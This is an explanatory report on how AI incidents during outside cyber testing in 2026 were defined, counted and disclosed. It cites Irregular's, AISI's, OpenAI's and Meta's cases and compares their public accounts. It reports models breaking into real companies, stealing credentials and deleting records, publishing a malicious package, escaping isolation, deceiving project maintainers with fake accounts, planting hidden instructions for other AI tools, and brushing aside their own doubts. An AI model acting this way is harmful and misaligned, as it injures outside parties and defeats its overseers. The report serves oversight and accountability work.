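# Disclosing safety incidents that occur when outsiders test AI models

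## How outside testing works and who learns when it goes wrong

Companies that build large AI models (developers) test them before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious damage, such as breaking into a company's network or making a pathogen. Developers run many of these tests themselves and give some to outside organisations (testers), which may be contractors, non-profits or government bodies.

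Testing a model's hacking skill carries a particular risk because the model has to attack something. The target should be fake, but in 2026 it sometimes was not. Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with a single contractor. Some of these affected parties had noticed nothing until someone told them. Whether anyone tells them depends a good deal on how the developer and tester arranged the test, who holds the records, and what the two have agreed to keep confidential.

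### Why developers use outsiders, and who the outsiders are

A developer that tests its own model may see what it hopes to see, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against this "self-confirmation" as one reason for bringing in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, describes three uses for outside testers in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm the developer's results by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods to see whether the developer's conclusions hold. They can also supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks, which matters a lot in hacking and biology.

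The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* Testers therefore usually need the developer's permission. "You have to stay on their good side," one interviewee told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), attributing short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

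The contractor at the centre of the 2026 incidents is Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs. The news site ComplexDiscovery reported that it raised $80 million in September 2025 and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Developers pay Irregular to build and run security tests, so it has a commercial reason to keep their confidence. It may also run the same test for several competing developers.

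METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies, among other things, how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It runs on donations but also accepts free model access and usage from developers, and it publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests models for biological risk. Readers learn about its work largely from the developers' own publications. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports and found that all of them included versions of SecureBio's virology test but gave differing amounts of detail about how the developer had run it.

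Compensation is a poor way to tell these groups apart, because OpenAI offers it to all its outside assessors, as money or free use of its models, and some decline it. OpenAI says compensation never depends on the result.

Government institutes are further removed from the market. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers and publishes findings under its own name, such as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on an Anthropic model. OpenAI also works with AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Even a government tester needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model with its filters off. A good result from any of these bodies does not certify that a model is safe, and AISI itself has called the science too young to give confident assurances of safety.

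### A cyber test from start to finish

The work begins with a contract. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company has published extracts from its contracts. One extract counts the outputs of unreleased models as confidential information, together with any work the tester produces by using them. The tester may publish research, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI presents the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published reports after going through it. Read literally, though, the clause also covers the record of a test that went wrong. A tester bound by it could not simply post that record online. (Another extract permits disclosures that the law requires.)

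Next, the developer supplies the model, often with reduced safeguards. A model sold to the public comes with monitoring for misuse and with classifiers, which are filters that read inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests. For a cyber test, the developer may switch these off. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it wants to measure what the underlying model can do, and a filter would hide that. The models in Anthropic's incidents had no classifiers or monitoring but kept their safety training. Some tests go further and use a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained further to answer any request, including harmful ones.

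This leaves the walls around the test doing most of the protective work. Those walls belong to the test environment, meaning the computers and network on which the test runs, and in the cases at issue here the tester built it. Two designs are common:

- In a **capture-the-flag test**, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The task leaves the method open.
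- A **cyber range** is a whole simulated network that imitates a real one, on which the model may have to work through many steps. A range can have a flag at the end of it too.

*Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a demanding test of this sort, which Irregular built to check whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access data the employee had no right to see. Irregular's engineers invented a company, built its systems, and gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses where it should look.

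Such tests are elaborate because simple ones can mislead. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Some testers connect the environment to the internet on purpose for the same reason. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so a model without a connection may seem less dangerous than it is. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for allowing access in the July test that went wrong. Irregular calls controlled access critical at times, but concedes that it may let a model go beyond the boundaries of the exercise. In Irregular's own incidents, the connection was a set-up error, and the developers had told the models that they were offline.

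Opinion has since moved towards testing without internet access. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access case by case. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked partners to run cyber tests offline by default and said it would work through exceptions with them.

The testers then start the runs. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and a transcript is the record of that run, including the model's written reasoning and its actions. Irregular says that testing before a release typically takes at least thousands of simulations, covering the new model and at least one older model for comparison, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. AISI's exercise was much smaller, with 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In the incidents that Anthropic later analysed in depth, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

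Nobody reads all of the transcripts. Automated monitoring is of limited help, because ordinary security tools raise an alarm at signs of hacking, and in a hacking test nearly everything looks like hacking. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a batch of 5,000 runs would probably contain no incident, and a spot check of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly miss one that was there. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. An organisation can therefore hold the complete record of an incident for months without knowing that it happened.

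The tester sends its results to the developer, which uses them to decide on safeguards and release. The developer may summarize them in the system card, the public report that accompanies a new model. The tester may also publish a fuller account, within the limits of its contract. These channels are meant for findings about what the model can do, so harm caused by the test itself has to be reported in other ways.

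### Who may need to be told

When a developer or an outside tester discovers a problem, it tells the other first, because both have runs to stop and records to search. In 2026, Anthropic found its incidents and told Irregular, while OpenAI heard from its testers, according to its August post on the AISI and Irregular cases (OpenAI, 2026). The developer also needs to know because only it can investigate how it trained the model and change the training.

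When a contractor's test goes wrong, it is easy to overlook that its other clients may be affected too. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain, and models from several clients targeted the real domain. A developer that isn't told about such a fault has no particular reason to recheck old transcripts, but warning it may reveal something about a competitor's unreleased model. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers. It waited to publish its own account until those clients had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes."

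Affected parties need the most specific information, and they need it soonest. They have to fix the flaw the model used to get in, replace any stolen passwords, and find out what data left their systems, and they may have to warn their own customers. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the intrusion. People other than the owner of the machine the model entered can also be affected. After its incident, AISI worked with GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, to remove what the models had left there and notify the individual users the models had dealt with. If a model finds a previously unknown flaw in a product, the product's maker also needs to be told so it can fix the flaw.

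A regulator that receives incident reports from many companies can notice when the same fault or contractor keeps turning up, a pattern that a company seeing only its own incidents might miss. It can also check whether companies are meeting their obligations. It needs comparable facts more than technical detail.

The public here includes other developers and testers with no contract linking them to the event. They can look for the same mistake only if they know about it, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their records as it had. Ordinary readers want to know whether they can believe what the companies tell them about their models. The developers chose what to publish, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) called this "an extraordinary amount of trust to place in companies" racing to build powerful systems. A public account that outsiders can check partly answers this complaint,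 but one that names nobody and releases no records requires readers to extend more of the same trust, even when there are good reasons to leave things out, such as the privacy of the affected party.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Two months before the July incidents, the Frontier Model Forum argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that people were treating three different activities as one.

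**Information sharing** is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It doesn't need a specific event to trigger it, and information flows in several directions. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust, so participants stop sharing if they expect to be fined or sued for what they disclose.

**Incident reporting** means formally notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. Reports go one way, typically from company to government, within a fixed period after the event. A law, regulation or agreement usually requires them, although a company can also report voluntarily.

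**Incident response** is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. It happens in real time. The developer's technical, legal and security staff normally lead it, with outside help when needed.

The AISI case shows how one event can call for more than one of these. Shutting down the runs and isolating the machines was response. Under the Forum's scheme, working with GitHub to clean up was also response. Passing on AISI's lessons about monitoring was information sharing. If a rule had required a notice to a regulator, that notice would have been incident reporting.

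The distinction is useful mainly because a system that does one of these jobs well can do another badly. A legal deadline that assumes a company has already found the root cause will produce unreliable reports. A rule that covers every odd event may make the serious ones harder to notice. The Forum would leave most near misses (events that could have harmed an outsider but did not) to voluntary sharing. It represents the companies that would have to report, and it wants them to have a say in the definitions, but its warning about vague thresholds is still sound.

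The scheme does not fit outside testing well. The Forum lists affected parties among those involved in incident response but does not say who should contact them when the developer and tester share the work. Publishing an account for anyone to read does not clearly fit any of the three. As of May 2026, the Forum's information-sharing agreement had operated only among its six member companies. These did not include Irregular, which was in a position to see that a single faulty test had affected several of them.

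### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in OpenAI's internal testing, with no outside tester involved, brought most of this to light. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards in a hacking test, had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated environment and onto the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and OpenAI later engaged METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, to assess the models' behaviour.

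Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its past test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found three incidents, all in Irregular's environments, and alerted the contractor. Irregular, whose environments had also been used to test other developers' models, notified OpenAI soon afterwards. AISI discovered its incident separately that month, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

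## What happened in the 2026 tests, and what counts as an incident

Irregular's test environments were online by mistake, whereas AISI had connected its own on purpose. Journalists have nevertheless called both kinds of event escapes, hacks and models going rogue. The wording matters because developers, testers and regulators can't settle what to report until they agree on what happened, and a count of incidents means little unless readers know what it includes.

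### Break-ins from Irregular's environments

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 all happened during capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic's prompts wrongly told the models that they were offline and put no limit on where a model could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had explained which systems were in scope.

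The name clash caused the most damage. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found that it could reach a real company with the same name, and broke into it. The model took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

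Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name doesn't belong to an existing company or website. This time the real domain was obscure and they missed it. In the vast majority of runs, the model went to the fake company's internal addresses, as instructed. Irregular now wants to repeat the name check before each run, since anyone can register a matching domain after the engineers pick a name.

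In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not known the company existed when it uploaded the package. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scenario was staged.

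The last of the three involved an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It later found that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

OpenAI's case looks much like the name clash. Its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI reported that Irregular had identified no effect beyond the site's own data, though the audit was still under way. Irregular also described a model that went to a different site with a similar name and obtained credentials that someone had posted publicly. Irregular did not say whose model it was.

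Much less came out about Meta. On 6 August, after the news site The Information broke the story, the company confirmed that a model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). A spokesperson promised a full retrospective "once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

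The reason for the open internet connection is not fully settled. The companies usually call it a "misconfiguration", but Anthropic also blamed a misunderstanding with its partner. A source told Axios, for *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had different expectations because they had not fully agreed on procedures. Irregular maintains that the access was unintentional. These accounts could all be partly true if Irregular used connections in some tests and nobody confirmed whether these tests should have one. The cause affects how to prevent a repeat, because an engineer can catch a technical mistake by checking the connection, but avoiding a misunderstanding requires a written agreement about the set-up. Irregular has said it will document each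 test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

### The AISI incident

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with one it already used. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs.

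In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes and failed. It then guessed that its target inside the range was fetching software from GitHub, and chose a real developer's project that had no link to the test. It proposed a change containing harmful code, invented people to vouch for the change, and emailed the project's maintainers. A suspicious outsider tried the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The model denied this, backed itself up with a second fake account, and tried again. The maintainers never accepted the change. The model kept going until it reached the limit on how much text it could process, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

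AISI also found that agents had planted hidden instructions meant to steer other people's AI coding tools. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's model had left in public view. It also made a server holding harmful files reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work, and OpenAI knows of no evidence that an outside system contacted the server.

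AISI traced this behaviour to several causes. The models were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task look impossible without going out of scope. XenoSpectrum reports that ten Mythos 5 runs had this error and that the model pursued the forbidden route in seven of them. These are not the same ten runs as those with unsanctioned actions. The error can't be the whole explanation, because the model also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the models how they could and could not use the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as intended, needed such instructions. It had accepted the risk of open access with weaker models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

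### Four kinds of event

Four terms help distinguish these cases. Each describes a different aspect of an event (the set-up, the barrier, the permission or the result), so more than one can apply to the same event.

A **misconfiguration** is a mistake in the set-up, such as Irregular's open connection or AISI's faulty prompt. It is a poor name for the whole event because it covers only what people did. A test environment left online by mistake harms nobody if the model never looks beyond its target. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the model during a test. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned. A company that reports only the misconfiguration leaves out what its model did.

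An **escape** happens when a model gets past a real barrier. The Hugging Face incident qualifies because OpenAI found that its models had exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure to gain internet access. By contrast, Anthropic's models left through what the company called "an open path". Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) drew the same distinction, and the experts it interviewed attributed the incidents to preventable weaknesses in the environments. Osmonbekov, however, wrote that Anthropic's models had exploited weaknesses in their testing environments, which makes it sound as if they had broken through a barrier. The word "escape" can be too imprecise even for the Hugging Face incident. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) objects to an AI-generated summary of that incident because the phrase "escaped virtual containment"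 combines several distinct boundary failures.

Anyone reporting or denying an escape should therefore name the barrier. AISI ran its models on virtual machines, which kept them away from its other systems, but it put no comparable barrier between them and the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the lack of such a barrier the most surprising part of the report and the attacks that followed "entirely unsurprising". AISI wrote in August that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its systems. In October, according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic read eight further runs and found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of them. Whether that was an attempted escape depends on what the password protected.

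An **unsanctioned action** is something the model did outside the scope the tester had authorised. Where the tester has allowed internet access, as AISI had, there may be no barrier to break, so the model's actions can be judged only against what the tester authorised. AISI's prompt listed the networks the models could attack and put several systems off limits. AISI classed GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them. The attacks on websites in Irregular's tests were also unsanctioned, even though Anthropic's prompts set no such limits, because only a website's owner can authorise an attack on it and neither the developer nor the tester owned these sites.

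A **near miss** in outside testing is a case where something went wrong that could have harmed an outsider but did not. It roughly corresponds to a "hazard" as defined by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD calls an event an incident if harm has occurred and a hazard if harm is plausible but has not occurred. Hazards are a much wider class than near misses because they don't require anything to have gone wrong. For example, the OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Models Raise Global Security Concerns* (2026) applies the label to worries about what Anthropic's Mythos model might make possible, with no particular test or attack involved.

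By these definitions, the Hugging Face case was an escape followed by unsanctioned actions. The Irregular cases combined a misconfiguration with unsanctioned actions and did real damage. AISI's case involved unsanctioned actions taken with permitted access, and whether it was also a near miss depends on what counts as harm.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

A usable definition of an incident in outside testing is any case where the model attacks, deceives or makes changes to a person, account or system outside the test without the owner's permission. The definition doesn't consider what the model believed, whether it succeeded, whether harm was proven or whether it stopped, and each of these omissions needs to be justified.

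In July, Anthropic described its models as working under the false belief that everything within reach belonged to the exercise. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". After the July account, it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI run's transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. When the environment looked more real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence became unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of output from the incident without the preceding context, they were much more likely than the original to read the output as coming from a real system.

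AISI's own researchers reached a similar view in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), after replaying the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as a simulation. A model acting on an honest mistake does need a different fix from one that ignores the evidence, but that distinction is a matter for the investigation afterwards. A definition of an incident based on what the model believed would depend on the model's own explanation of itself, and the company whose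 passwords were stolen is harmed whatever the model believed.

Failure is a stronger reason not to count an attack as an incident, because a failed attack does less harm than a successful one. AISI described its agents' most serious attempts as unsuccessful, and the maintainers refused the code. But parts of the attempt succeeded. The model opened fake accounts, which GitHub confirmed broke its terms of service, and it deceived and pestered real people. A diagram in the technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that when the suspicious outsider tested the code, the agent briefly had access to that person's isolated test machine. AISI itself wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If a reporting rule covered only successful attacks, whether AISI had anything to report would have depended on how careful a stranger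 was. The server that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed is a better example of a near miss, since there is no evidence that anything outside ever connected to it.

Investigators may report that they have found no harm before they have finished looking. Anthropic's July account of the name clash described stolen credentials and access to a database, but the company did not report deleted records until September. AISI, by contrast, became more confident that there had been no harm. In August it had "not identified any resulting real-world harm", and by October AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused", while still calling the event a serious incident. The firmer claim may well be right, since AISI had had nearly three months to look. But when someone has to decide whether to warn an affected party, nobody will know whether later findings will reveal more harm or rule it out.

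The research model that stopped by itself had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic was right to mention that it stopped, because a model that recognises a real target and withdraws is behaving better than one that carries on. But later experiments suggest that it stopped by luck, because when Anthropic restarted the run from different points, the model kept attacking on most of the other paths. Stopping reduces the severity of an incident, but the affected company still had a break-in to deal with.

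### Six runs, three incidents or one issue

Anthropic counted three incidents in July. One could also count the six runs, the 15 machines that ran harmful code, or the roughly 9,000 scanned targets in the same disclosure. Irregular, by contrast, wrote that all the disclosures after 30 July were "not materially separate incidents" because they concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario.

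That reasonably describes the name clash, which affected several of Irregular's customers. It does not fit everything Anthropic found, because its three incidents each came from a different fictional scenario. The company name does not explain the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets, while the open connection explains all three incidents but was not confined to one scenario. An engineer looking for the fault to fix has good reason to count causes, but for an affected party, break-ins that share a cause are still separate break-ins.

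The developers' own totals add up to five incidents: three from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The number of affected organisations could be smaller, because several customers' models targeted the same real domain, so one company may appear in more than one developer's total. It could also be larger, because Anthropic's "three organizations" are the ones whose systems its models got into, and the 15 systems that ran the package did not all belong to the security company.

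The choice of unit matters even more once someone turns the counts into rates. Anthropic's July figures work out at one run in about 23,500. AISI's work out at one run in about 12, or 8%. On the face of it, models misbehaved about 1,900 times as often in AISI's tests as in Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things:

| | Anthropic's July search | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an event | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |
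| What counted | Unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems | Any out-of-scope action on the live internet, successful or not |
| Internet access | Usually off, left on by mistake in some tests | On in every run |
| Method of review | AI-led search of old transcripts | Automated scan and expert reading |

The different standards for what counted, shown in the table, would be enough on their own to rule out a comparison. Under Anthropic's standard, AISI's count of ten runs might fall to one or none because the serious attempts failed, and AISI would then have the lower rate. Anthropic's count of six might rise under AISI's standard, which would also include a run in which a model probed a real website without success.

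Opportunity also differs, since a model can't attack a real company without an internet connection. Anthropic searched runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, but the models may not have had a live connection and a reason to use it in all of them. If, for illustration, only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs combined a working connection with a target the model struggled to reach, six runs would be 0.6%, about 140 times the published rate. A search that misses events also makes the rate look lower. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, which involved one more run.

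Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. This brought the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million. That rate was nearly 3,000 times lower than July's because the denominator was so much larger, not because the models had changed.

AISI's 8% also has weaknesses. It averages over models with very different rates, which were 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs), 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35) and zero for the other five. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and their rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3%. The zero isn't very reassuring either, because with no events in 44 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. Those runs were also split among five models, so the rate for any one of them is even less certain.

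The runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left behind, so one bad run could make another more likely. The count of 19 actions is even less reliable. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two "actions" consisted of reusing another agent's token, trying to get around account-recovery and request limits, and registering accounts with outside providers, which another reviewer could have counted as three or four actions. AISI wrote that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and clustered into a few connected behaviours.

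These numbers are all correct. The useful figure for comparing models is the share of runs in which each model took a defined kind of action, under the same conditions and with the same access. For judging the damage, it is the number of people and organisations affected. Readers can work out whichever figure they need if a public account reports the faults, runs, actions and affected parties separately.

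### Which of tens of thousands to report

The number of reported incidents became much larger in late September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of them. The figure came from unnamed sources and used a much lower threshold than the summer's disclosures. It counted cases in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", including getting round safety restrictions, escaping test environments, taking over websites, creating message boards, self-prompting and trying to bypass monitors. The total included both failed and successful attempts. The events came from internal testing and from the real world, so outside tests can account for only some of them. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave.

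Red-teaming of this kind can produce many attempts quickly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, half a million runs would yield 7,500 attempts, and 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. According to Mills's sources, the companies' testing involved hundreds of thousands of runs or more. Much of the total could therefore be models doing what a test was designed to provoke, without getting out of the test environment.

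The rest still deserve attention. Mills described the events as comparable to what OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding days, which included agents leaking 53 images from ChatGPT users, a breach of an Australian government website, and attempts to hack other sites. Most of the tens of thousands of events were not known to have caused real-world harm, but "most" is a weak assurance at this scale. If the total were 20,000, the statement could be true whether a few dozen or nearly 10,000 had caused harm.

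The best published evidence on how many flagged events remain after review comes from Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, and the company ended up with the four incidents it already knew about. This suggests that very few flagged events are serious break-ins. But Anthropic reported finding no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out many milder ones, and the argument about thresholds is mostly about milder cases. The search also covered only Anthropic's records, and Anthropic's own model did the second review.

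Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the tens of thousands of cases deserve disclosure, and the answer depends on the audience. Misbehaviour provoked in a sealed red-teaming exercise is best published as a rate, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, because readers would learn less from thousands of separate notices than from a percentage and a description of the test. If a model broke into a real system, took or altered data, or deceived a real person, the affected party should be told individually, and there is a strong case for a public account. All of the Irregular break-ins meet that standard, and so does AISI's worst run, although its attack failed.

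Scanning falls in between. Machines on the internet receive automated probes all the time, so 9,000 notices about one more probe would waste everybody's attention. The company that the research model got into needed its own notice, but for the others, one sentence in the public account giving the size of the scan was enough.

Failures that harm nobody are the easiest to leave out of a disclosure, but one of them might have been the most useful thing to report in these tests. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July went back to April. In most of the runs that Irregular described, the model stayed inside the simulation, so the open connection did no harm and went unnoticed. If someone had noticed it during one of those runs and warned every developer using the environment, some of the later break-ins might not have happened. Such a warning needs to reach only a few engineers, and it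 doesn't have to name a victim or reveal much about an unreleased model.

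## What the public reports said and left out

The five organisations that first wrote about the 2026 incidents had no common template. Anthropic published a long post about its own search on 30 July. On 4 August, AISI released a post and a separate technical report, and OpenAI covered the incidents at both testers in one shorter post. Meta gave reporters a statement on 5 August. Irregular published a post about its investigation in mid-August. The accounts differ greatly in how much they say about basic points, such as which model did it and what it took.

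### The five accounts side by side

The tables below cover only these first accounts, because several of the organisations later added to or corrected theirs. "Absent" means that the organisation did not answer the question.

| First account | Number of incidents | Models named | Dates given | Cause | Safeguards in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | 3, in 6 runs | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5; the third only as a research model | Month of the earliest incident (April); each step of the search | Internet left on after a misunderstanding with Irregular | Safety training only; no classifiers or monitoring |
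| AISI, 4 August | 1, with 19 actions in 10 runs | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Start and end of the behaviour; discovery and containment | Internet on by choice; faulty prompts; no live monitoring | Cyber classifiers off |
| OpenAI, 4 August | 2, one at each tester | GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI; absent for Irregular | Full for AISI; for Irregular, only the day it told OpenAI | AISI: internet on by choice. Irregular: misconfiguration | Reduced; details only for AISI |
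| Meta, 5 August | 1 | Absent | Absent | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Absent |
| Irregular, mid-August | Absent ("a handful of cases") | Absent | Absent | Internet left on by mistake; invented name matched a real domain | Absent |

| First account | Harm found | Affected parties notified | Evidence released | Remedies with owners or deadlines | Outside review promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
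| Anthropic | Stolen credentials; access to several hundred database rows; 15 machines ran a harmful package | Two of three reached | None yet; one transcript promised within a week | Remedies listed; owners and deadlines absent | Yes, in talks with METR |
| AISI | None found, though some actions had limited effects | GitHub, the users involved and others | Technical report | Remedies listed; owners and deadlines absent | Yes, by METR; scope not settled |
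| OpenAI | Irregular's test: a real website exploited, no wider effect found so far | Yes for Irregular's test, without details | None of its own | Internal review "in the coming weeks"; owner absent | Absent |
| Meta | A vulnerability exploited; extent absent | Absent | None | Absent | Absent; promised its own retrospective |
| Irregular | Stolen credentials; access to a live database | Yes, without details | None | Remedies listed; owners and deadlines absent | Absent |

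OpenAI's account gave more detail about the AISI test than about the Irregular test. For the AISI test, it described the prompt and listed both of the model's unsanctioned actions. For the Irregular test, it did not say which model broke into the website, when, or in how many runs. This is probably because OpenAI could only pass on what each tester had told it. AISI had a report ready, while Irregular was still auditing its records. A developer that wants to publish a good account of an outside test needs either the tester's records or a tester that will publish its own.

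Anthropic gave more detail about harm than the others, but its phrase "several hundred rows of production data" didn't show what kind of data the model had taken. The phrase could describe a product catalogue. In September, Anthropic specified that the downloaded data included users' email addresses and chat histories. The model had counted 433 users and labelled them as real. Judging the damage requires knowing the kind of data taken at least as much as the number of rows.

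Meta's statement, as carried by Shepparton News, gave little beyond a cause, and further details came from unnamed sources. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported for The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, noted that Meta had not confirmed the name or the fuller story. Yet a letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), dated two days after the statement, treated the name as something Meta had disclosed. The letter also questioned Meta's containment, its real-time detection, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards, none of which the statement had covered. Saying so little did not end the discussion, and it left Meta with less control over whether the details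 in circulation were right.

### Criticism of Irregular's post

Reporters had been pressing Irregular for a total since early August. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, the company declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients. It said there were "no current open issues" but would not say whether "issue" meant a set-up error or an undisclosed incident.

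In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists complained that Irregular's post gave no total count, no dates and no named owners for the repairs. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." He also objected to Irregular's reassurance that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. The companies that the models broke into were not customers, so the statement could be true and still mislead a hurried reader.

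Woodward's most useful complaint is that Irregular did not say which of its explanations for the name clash applied. Irregular wrote that its staff had overlooked the match, that the real domain was obscure, and that new domains appear all the time. These explanations imply different repairs. The first two are compatible, since people easily overlook an obscure site. But if both are true, Irregular's proposed remedy of repeating the name check before each run may not be enough. It would catch a domain registered after the first check, but a weak check could miss the same obscure site every time.

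Irregular said its logs were hard to monitor, which Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec called a problem to solve "before offering your testing services". Monitoring the logs is hard, but if the environment was supposed to be offline, as Irregular maintains, these incidents were easier to detect, because any traffic to the public internet was a warning sign regardless of what the model was trying to do.

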